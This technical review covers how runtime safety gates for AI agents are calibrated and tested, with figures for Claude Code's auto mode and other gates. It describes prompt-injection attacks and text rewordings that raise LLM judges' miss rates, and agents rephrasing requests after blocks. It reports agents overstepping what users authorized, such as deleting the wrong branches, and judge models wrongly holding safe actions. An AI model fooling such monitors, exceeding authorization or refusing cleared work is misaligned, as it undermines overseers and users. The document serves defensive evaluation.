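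The average can also hide a rare kind of violation. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) calibrated gates that check each argument of a tool call for signs that untrusted text has changed it. Arguments that say where an action goes, such as a recipient or account, made up about 12% of the total. If every violation happened in these arguments, a 1% limit on violations across all arguments would permit violations in about 8% of them.

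The researchers solve this by calibrating a separate threshold for each type of field, but each type then needs enough examples of its own. Each model had 145–531 calibration fields for destinations, enough for a 1% limit, but at most 22 for credentials such as passwords. The lowest limit the method could support for credentials averaged 6.7% for the model with the most examples and 63.6% for the one with the fewest. The researchers therefore pool the rarest types, which brings back some of the averaging. They also acknowledge that fields from the same run may be correlated, so the number of fields can overstate the amount of evidence.

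### Guarantees that cover the other error

Many published methods calibrate on safe or successful runs instead of violations, so they limit false alarms but guarantee nothing about missed violations. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) does this for a system that intervenes while a language model generates text, and limits how often the system interrupts a safe answer.

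With too few examples, such a method fails in the opposite direction. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sets an alarm for robots from the highest score in each successful run. At a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold becomes infinite if there are fewer than 19 such runs, and the alarm never goes off.

A large sample doesn't always prevent this. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a warning system for language-model agents with a 10% limit on false alarms. In 25 of the experiment's 48 runs, the system gave no warnings. Its risk scale was coarse, and successful runs had reached the highest level so often that warning at that level would have exceeded the limit. A gate with such a threshold would allow every unsafe action while meeting its stated limit.

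### What the calibration examples have to resemble

All of these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration examples together with the new cases wouldn't change the probabilities. The guarantee for Ray's gate requires the unsafe actions that the agent will propose to be exchangeable with the known ones, but it doesn't require the steps within a run to be independent.

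This is hard to satisfy because most developers have few real violations and so calibrate on planted attacks from a benchmark. Violations in deployment may come from an overeager agent that deletes the wrong branch, and the judge may score these lower. Changing the agent's model can also change what its violations look like. The guarantee includes no check for such changes, so the developer has to keep auditing allowed actions and recalibrate when the mix of violations changes.

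The need for 399 violations comes from dividing *δ* by the number of steps. Ray shows how to avoid this by calibrating on whole runs. For each recorded run, the developer takes the lowest score the judge gave to any violation, because the gate misses a violation whenever the threshold is above that score. A run without violations gets a value of infinity. The threshold is the ⌊(*n* + 1)*δ*⌋-th smallest of these values, where *n* is the number of runs.

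At a *δ* of 5%, 19 runs are enough for the threshold to exist, however long the runs are. With 199 runs, of which 20 contain a violation, the threshold would be the tenth-smallest of those 20 runs' lowest scores. The method doesn't need to assume that every run has the worst-case number of violations, so it can set a much higher threshold. However, the recorded runs as a whole have to be exchangeable with future ones, including in length, tasks and how often violations occur. Someone also has to label every violation in each run.

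### When the judge's input can be reworded

An attacker who can add text to what the judge reads can make a violation look safer without changing what the action does. Ray measures this with a robustness margin, *η*, here the largest increase in the miss rate that any permitted rewording can cause at any threshold. (It is unrelated to the *η* in the sample-size rule above.) If the developer calibrates on ordinary violations and attackers then reword every step, the chance of an unsafe run is at most

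*δ* + *Hη*.

With a *δ* of 5%, 20 steps and a margin of 1%, the limit rises from 5% to 25%. With a margin of 5%, it exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative.

A developer who knows the margin can allow for it by calibrating each step to *δ*/*H* − *η* instead of *δ*/*H*. For the 20-step run, *δ*/*H* is 0.25%, so this works only if the margin is smaller than that. With a margin of 0.1%, the target for each step becomes 0.15%, and the developer needs at least 666 violations instead of 399.

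Measured margins are far larger. Ray added the same 16 tokens of text, chosen in advance, to each of the 35 attackers' instructions, and kept the threshold at 50 out of 100. Eleven judges had complete results, including:

| Judge | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 11% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 29% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 20% |
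| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 14% |

The miss rate rose by between 0.20 and 0.60 for eight of the 11 judges, more than chance would explain. The results for the other three were inconclusive. The rate rose slightly for one and fell for two, both Claude models. Since the margin covers every permitted rewording, it is at least as large as this rewording's effect. Even a rise of 0.20 would make the limit for a five-step run useless.

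Using two judges didn't solve the problem. In a secondary test, Ray tried 12 rewordings on each of 34 instructions that the judges had originally flagged, and counted the most effective one for each. The miss rate rose by 0.45 for one judge and 0.64 for the other. It still rose by 0.41 for a gate that blocked whenever either judge objected, because the same rewording often fooled both. The rises are probably larger than they would be for all violations, because he chose cases the judges had caught.

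These tests used short instructions without the surrounding conversation, and newer judges may resist this addition. But a judge's failure against it shows that a threshold calibrated on ordinary violations can't be trusted against an attacker. The result for the Claude models doesn't show that their thresholds can be trusted, because a different rewording might work on those models. Where possible, the developer should keep attacker-controlled text out of the judge's input, or enforce the most important limits with a written rule that doesn't depend on that text.

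### Runs with the gate switched on

All the rates so far come from scoring fixed lists of actions. Ray also ran an agent through AgentDojo with the gate in place, so that a blocked call could change what the agent did next. The agent used a model with 7 billion parameters and worked on banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while planted instructions tried to divert it. He ran 949 episodes in each condition:

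| Gate | Calls stopped | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Light | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The strict gate clearly reduced attacks. After Ray accounted for differences between the types of task, the light gate's effect could have been due to chance. The two gates used different judges and different thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show which judge was better.

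A gate that stopped 78% of calls at random would also prevent many attacks. If each attack needed one particular call and the agent never retried, about 10 of the 45 attacks would succeed. The strict gate allowed four, so its judge probably provided some of the protection, but much of it may have come from stopping so many calls.

The overall percentages also hide large differences between the office episodes and the rest. No attack succeeded in the 560 office episodes, even without a gate, but the strict gate still stopped 85% of the calls there and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. In the other 389 episodes, the attack success rate was 11.6% without a gate, 7.7% with the light one and 1.0% with the strict one.

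Ray then tried Gemma 2 9B, the reference judge from the fixed-list test, at three thresholds on the banking and messaging tasks. No threshold clearly reduced successful attacks. At the strictest setting on banking, the gate stopped 35% of calls, task completion fell from 41% to 33%, and successful attacks fell from 12 to 9 out of 144. This result would have been hard to predict from the judge's AUC of 0.81 on the fixed list.

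None of these percentages is a false-allow rate, because AgentDojo records whether an attack succeeded in an episode, not which calls were unsafe. Ray decided against labelling every call in a successful attack as unsafe, because many were harmless or part of the user's task. To get a false-allow rate from such runs, a tester has to label the individual calls.

### Failures that appeared only with a gate

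When Ray reran 389 of the tasks in pairs, five attacks succeeded only with the strict gate and 22 only with the light one. A gate can't execute an action itself, but Ray argues that a block can still lead to a successful attack by changing the rest of the run. An agent that can't finish one step may reread its messages, try another tool and come across a planted instruction it would otherwise have missed.

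Some of these cases may be noise. Without a gate, 38 attacks succeeded in the paired run and 45 succeeded on the same types of task in the first run, even though the settings were meant to keep the agent's behavior constant. Running each condition several times would show how many of the differences the gate caused.

Ungated runs contain no blocks, so even a perfect record of them can't show how an agent reacts to one. Ray proves this with two systems that behave identically until the gate intervenes. After a block, one stops safely and the other may propose a new violation. Their ungated logs and judge scores are the same, so no calculation from this data can distinguish them, even though they need different amounts of blocking to be safe.

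Suppose two refund agents each propose one unsafe refund per run, and the gate misses 10% of unsafe proposals. The first agent gives up when the gate blocks it, so 10% of its runs are unsafe. The second rephrases the request and tries up to four more times. If the misses are independent, 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of its runs are unsafe. A rule that stops the agent after three blocks in a row, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, would reduce this to 27%.

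A gate can also block fewer safe proposals, for the same rate of unsafe runs, if it uses the scores of proposals it has already blocked. Ray calculated this for a small model in which a block leads to one more proposal. The second proposal gets the same score whatever the first one scored, but it is unsafe 60% of the time if the first scored high and only 2% of the time if the first scored low. To keep unsafe runs to 5%, a gate that used the first score had to block an average of 0.55 safe proposals per run. A gate that used only the current score and step had to block 0.86, and a gate with a single fixed threshold had to block 1.14.

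An agent's response to being blocked can also undermine calibration on whole runs. Runs recorded without a gate don't contain the violations that an agent proposes after a block. Even if the gate was on, changing its threshold can change the runs. The developer should choose the threshold first, then test it on fresh runs with the gate active. The results apply only to that agent and that gate at the chosen threshold.

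### Thresholds that adapt during use

A fixed threshold becomes unreliable if the agent's tasks or tools change over months of use. One alternative is to adjust the threshold after every outcome. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced this method for prediction in general. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) applies it in a gate for software that controls mobile phone networks.

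Their gate predicts what an action, such as putting a radio cell to sleep, will do to the network. It draws a range of radius *q* around the prediction and allows the action only if the whole range is safe. After each step, it compares the prediction with what happened and updates the radius:

*q*ₜ₊₁ = max(0, *q*ₜ + *γ*(errₜ − *α*)).

Here errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't, *α* is the target error rate, and *γ* sets the size of the adjustment. With *α* at 0.10 and *γ* at 1, the radius grows by 0.9 after an error and shrinks by 0.1 otherwise. The radius therefore stays level when one outcome in ten falls outside the range.

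If prediction errors can't exceed *B*, the radius can never grow by more than *B* + *γ* in total. Adding up the updates over *T* steps then shows that the average error rate is at most

*α* + (*B* + *γ*)/(*γT*).

An allowed action can be unsafe only if the outcome fell outside the range, so the same limit applies to false allows per step. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, so it doesn't need exchangeability.

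The limit is weak for short runs. With *B* at 20 and the settings above, it is 80% after 30 steps, 12.1% after 1,000 and 10.2% after 10,000. In simulations of 27 to 35 steps with changing conditions, the range contained 84–85% of outcomes instead of the intended 90%. Few false allows resulted, because the gate had already refused the action in at least 70% of the steps with an error. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a version with limits on short-term errors, but Zhang and colleagues note that their bound doesn't carry over to such self-tuning versions.

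Even over a long period, the limit holds only on average, so errors may come in clusters. It also applies to false allows per step, not per allowed action. With a limit of 10% per step and an autonomy share of 20%, up to half of the actions a gate allows could be unsafe without exceeding the limit.

Feedback is the hardest requirement for a language-model gate to meet. The network reports its condition seconds after every step, even when the gate refused the action and nothing changed. A shop may learn that a refund was fraudulent only weeks later, and it may never learn whether a blocked refund would have been fraudulent.

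### A risk budget that the agent spends

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes giving the agent a fixed risk budget. Before each action, the gate calculates a cautious upper estimate of how much risk the action adds compared with a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. If the estimate fits within the remaining budget, the gate allows the action and subtracts the estimate. Otherwise, it blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a person.

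Suppose a refund agent starts with a budget of $10, and the gate measures risk by expected loss. A $400 refund with at most a 0.5% chance of being unsafe uses $2 of the budget, so $4 remains after three such refunds. A refund that would use $5 of the budget then has to go to a person, although the gate might have allowed it at the start.

The gate never subtracts more than remains in the budget, so the estimates for all executed actions add up to at most $10. If every estimate is at least as large as the true risk, the true risks also add up to at most $10. This limits the agent's risk but not the money it actually loses, because a single bad refund would still cost $400.

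The limit depends on the risk estimates being high enough for all the evaluated actions at once, with a stated probability such as 95%. Calibration on past examples can provide this if the actions don't respond to the estimates. But an agent that learns which actions get low estimates will propose more of them, including those whose risk the gate underestimates. Chen warns that ordinary conformal calibration generally fails here and leaves a general solution as an open problem. An operator could also get around the limit by starting new sessions or using a second agent, unless one limit covers them all. The paper covers the theory, and Chen reports the experiments separately.

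The adaptive threshold suits frequent decisions with small, reversible consequences and quick feedback, because errors there do little harm and can be used to adjust the threshold. A risk budget is better suited to payments and deletions, because it works without feedback during the run and stops the agent when the budget is used up. But the budget's own records won't show if the risk estimates are too low, so the operator still has to audit the actions the gate allowed.

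## Reading the error rates published for agent gates

Published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%. All of them may be correct, because the tests used different cases and counted different actions. To compare these rates, a reader needs to know the denominator, the source of the cases, any perturbations, the autonomy share and the uncertainty.

### Anthropic's figures for auto mode

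Anthropic tested auto mode on three samples. One contained 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' sessions. Another contained 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user authorized. The third contained 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. The table shows results for the judge's quick pass alone and for the full judge, which uses both passes.

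| Sample | Error | Quick pass alone | Full judge | 95% interval for the full judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employee tool calls | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3–0.5% |
| 52 overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 9–30% |
| 1,000 generated leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.4–7.3% |

Anthropic doesn't give intervals. Those in the last column are Wilson intervals calculated from the percentages, assuming independent cases. The 17% corresponds to about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could be half or almost twice as high. (The 6.6% would be 3.4 of 52 actions, so the percentages may be averages over repeated runs.)

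The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the judge may miss those more often. Anthropic also tuned the quick pass on its set of overeager actions and used such a set to decide what the judge should read. The 17% therefore comes partly from development data, which tends to give optimistic results.

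The false-allow rate is the share of allowed calls that are unsafe, and none of these percentages measures it. It depends partly on how common unsafe proposals are, which Anthropic doesn't report. With a miss rate of 17% and a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 0.017% of allowed calls would be unsafe if one in 1,000 proposed calls were unsafe, and about 0.17% if one in 100 were. The autonomy share is easier to estimate. If nearly all the employees' calls were safe, the judge allowed about 99.6% of them.

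A rate per session can also be much higher than a rate per call. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include at least one block. If each call had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session of 26 calls would have about a 10% chance of including a block.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history. A test of small perturbations could change only the words that express consent and check whether the judge's decision changes. Anthropic's three samples don't include such a test.

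### Later tests by Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published results from a two-week test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the judge, and Apollo then tested the new judge on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used one set to improve the judge, so the other, unseen set is better evidence. On the unseen set, the new judge caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old judge also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8%. Anthropic doesn't report the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. It also doesn't report a new false-block rate, so readers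 can't tell how much of the improvement came from blocking more actions overall.

Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Both figures are percentages of flagged sessions, so neither describes ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do riskier work.

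### Why an independent test found a miss rate of 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests whose limits the agent could easily misjudge. The requests were to cancel computing jobs, delete stored files or code branches, and restart services. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812. The oracle authorizes only the job that matches the ticket, the owner and the environment. A different job whose name differs by one letter is off limits.

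The researchers wrote 128 such prompts, varying how explicit the request was, how many targets it might cover and whether it affected development or production. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe and 111 were safe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8–87.4%, calculated by resampling whole prompts).

Ji and colleagues' counting rule accounts for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between their miss rate and Anthropic's 17%. They counted harmful changes as misses even when the agent made them through a route that the judge doesn't check. If we count only the actions that the judge evaluated, the miss rate falls to 70.3%.

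Most of the remaining difference probably comes from which cases each study tested. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic collected actions that someone had already recognized as going too far. The judge also receives no tool results, so it often can't determine who owns a job. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rate directly with the 17%. They describe that figure as coming from production traffic, but it comes from the 52 selected actions.

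The full counts reveal more than the miss rate:

| Task | Unsafe actions | Share blocked | Safe actions | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 32 | 47% | 57 | 11% |
| Delete stored files | 84 | 7% | 4 | 25% |
| Delete branches | 22 | 23% | 10 | 20% |
| Restart services | 4 | 25% | 40 | 33% |
| All | 142 | 19% | 111 | 20% |

Overall, auto mode blocked safe actions about as often as unsafe ones. It had an autonomy share of 81%, and 56% of the actions it allowed were unsafe, the same proportion as among all proposals. Blocking one action in five at random would have produced similar totals. But performance varied by task, which the totals don't show, and the gate distinguished safe from unsafe job cancellations fairly well. Retries also added false blocks, because when the gate blocked a restart command, the agent retried the restarts one by one.

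The gate responded more clearly to the level of risk than to authorization. When the request concerned production instead of development, the gate blocked 25% of unsafe actions, up from 12%, but also 35% of safe actions, up from 9%.

Denominators can cause confusion even within one paper. Ji and colleagues report a false-block rate of 29.5% for restarts, which is 13 of all 44 restart actions. Only 40 of those actions were safe, and 13 of 40 is 32.5%.

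The labels add some uncertainty. A language model labeled each action by comparing it with the oracle's list of permitted targets, and a person who checked 50 of the labels disagreed with six. Changing those six would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%, but the same error rate across all 253 actions would mean about 30 wrong labels. If all 30 were safe actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would be 76%, still far above 17%.

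On the 128 prompts, the agent completed 38 tasks safely without the gate and 42 with it. The agent ran each prompt only once in each condition, so a difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

### Tests of a changed gate or a smaller set of calls

A gate tested under a product's name may differ from the one in the product. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares approval methods for coding agents, includes "Claude Code Auto Mode". The researchers used the official program, rules and prompt, but replaced the judge's model with gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's original figures were for a judge that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Results for the modified version don't measure how often the standard judge makes mistakes.

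The way a tester presents an action can also determine the result. *Ajar* (2026) tested how auto mode judged tool calls chosen in advance. The researchers put each call in the agent's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, so that the agent would propose it. When they put the instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. This may be reasonable, because the judge treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user authorized. But testing only with user messages would have measured how the judge handles explicit requests, not how well it detects overreach.

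*Ajar* scores auto mode on fewer calls than the other defenses because the agent didn't propose all of the chosen ones. The missing calls may not be a random selection. A fair comparison would score every defense on only the calls that all of them received.

### What reversed evidence shows in SteerBench-Work

In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) tested language models as gates in 106 written scenarios from fields such as finance, law and medicine. Each model received the user's request, the proposed action and the evidence, and either allowed the action or held it for review. The correct answer was "allow" in 56 scenarios and "hold" in 50. Serdar and Mertayak ran each of 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting five times per scenario and scored the majority decision.

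The models wrongly held 471 of 1,677 safe cases (28.1%) and wrongly allowed 15 of 1,500 unsafe cases (1.0%). These counts give an autonomy share of 38% and a false-allow rate of 1.2%. Allowing every safe action and nothing else would have given an autonomy share of about 53%.

These low error rates for unsafe actions have two weaknesses. The 1,500 cases come from only 50 scenarios, and Serdar and Mertayak report that most misses come from one of them, about a calendar invitation. For each of the 18 combinations with no misses, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 5.8%, based on 50 scenarios. The majority vote can also hide misses. If a model allows an unsafe action in two of five trials, the benchmark counts no miss, although a gate that decides once would allow that action 40% of the time.

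To test whether the models responded to evidence, the researchers wrote "mirrors" of well-known incidents, which resemble the originals but reverse the evidence so that the action is safe. One original scenario is based on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued unlawful debt notices. An agent is about to send 12,400 notices, although a legal review has found the method unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly held the action. In the mirror, an agent is about to send one notice after signed checks have confirmed the legal basis, the recipient's eligibility and due process. Only six of the 30 combinations allowed it.

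Overall, the models were right on 98.5% of the original incidents but only 63.8% of the mirrors, a gap of 34.6 percentage points. This suggests that many models keep responding to signs of danger after the evidence has cleared them. The same pattern appeared in 33 other scenarios that had a warning sign and evidence that cleared it but no famous incident, where the models were right 76.8% of the time.

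The gap depends heavily on who decides the correct answers. It shrank to about four points when Serdar and Mertayak replaced their own labels with the majority labels of three human raters, who presumably thought that some of the mirrored actions should also wait for approval. The prompt may also have encouraged this caution. It instructed the models to ask a person about materially risky actions, and the reasons it listed included "external", "sensitive" and "costly", which could all describe a debt notice.

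The mirrors also aren't small perturbations. The two Robodebt cases differ in the number of recipients and the method as well as the evidence, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The two percentages come from 24 incidents and 13 mirrors, not 24 matched pairs.

Most importantly, an error on a mirror is a false block. To test for false allows, a tester should take a safe action that the gate allows and change one decisive fact, such as replacing "legal review passed" with "legal review failed". If the gate still allows the action, that is a false allow. This test still wouldn't cover record errors, such as a failed review recorded as "passed".

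Software can also change the evidence by accident. In 17 scenarios, the benchmark's software had inferred a risk flag from keywords, such as "score" in the names of audit tools. Without these scenarios, the false-block rate was 19.4% and the miss rate 1.25%. The other scenarios may be easier, so the comparison doesn't prove that the flags caused the extra blocks. Serdar and Mertayak didn't test how rewording the prompt affects the results.

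### Reports of zero failures

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents ten times on each of 72 scenarios with planted instructions. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, also reports zeros for a system that checks an agent's permissions before each operation. In 33 tasks, the system allowed 0 of 119 unauthorized effects and made 0 of 119 false denials. The one-sided 95% upper limits are:

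| Test | Result | If every attempt is independent | If only scenarios or tasks are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, per Claude model | 0 of 720 attacks | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| Agent libOS, unauthorized effects | 0 of 119 | 2.5% | 8.7% |

Neither limit necessarily applies to real use, because the testers wrote the cases instead of drawing them at random from an agent's work. If the test set doesn't change, a developer may also have already fixed every failure it could reveal. Zhang says the results describe the tested configuration and are not "population-level rates".

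Zhang uses 119 as the denominator for both unauthorized effects and false denials. If those 119 operations include both safe and unsafe ones, the unauthorized-effect rate isn't a miss rate, which is divided by the number of unsafe attempts alone. If 20 of the operations were unsafe attempts, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 14%.

The zero in the auto mode result mainly reflects how well the models resisted the attacks, which rarely succeeded even without the gate. In the mode that skips permission checks, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, or about two in 2,160 if all three models faced 720 attacks each. The testers had also optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks optimized against the newer ones might work better.

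The same test also covered Auto-review, a similar gate in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review. The gate appears to have prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This is stronger evidence of a gate's effect than auto mode's attack success rate of zero, although Auto-review's rate was higher. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, so these figures may be out of date. Neither gate's attack success rate measures how much useful work it blocked.

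Some proposals for gates contain no measured error rates. Koch's governance framework, for example, can help a developer write a policy, but it offers no evidence of how often a gate would apply that policy correctly.

### A reporting checklist

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reporting tests of runtime gates. It covers the policy and its oracle, the target error rates, the agent's response to blocks, and the assumptions behind any guarantee. Together with the quantities needed for a residual false-allow rate, it gives this checklist:

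1. Name the gate's exact version, including its model, prompt and threshold, and list which actions it checks.
2. State the policy, the source of the correct labels, their error rate, and which data the gate treats as trustworthy.
3. Explain how the cases were chosen, what share were unsafe, and whether anyone used them to adjust the gate.
4. Declare the perturbation budget, and say whether the tester drew deviations at random or searched for the worst one.
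5. Give the number of proposals, allowed actions, unsafe proposals and false allows, so that readers can calculate each rate.
6. Label the false-allow rate as worst-case or expected, and as in-budget or total, and report the autonomy share beside it.
7. Give an interval based on the number of independent cases.
8. Say whether the agent can see that the gate blocked an action, and compare runs of the same tasks with and without the gate.
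9. For a calibrated threshold, describe the calibration cases, why future cases should resemble them, and how much rewording the guarantee allows for.
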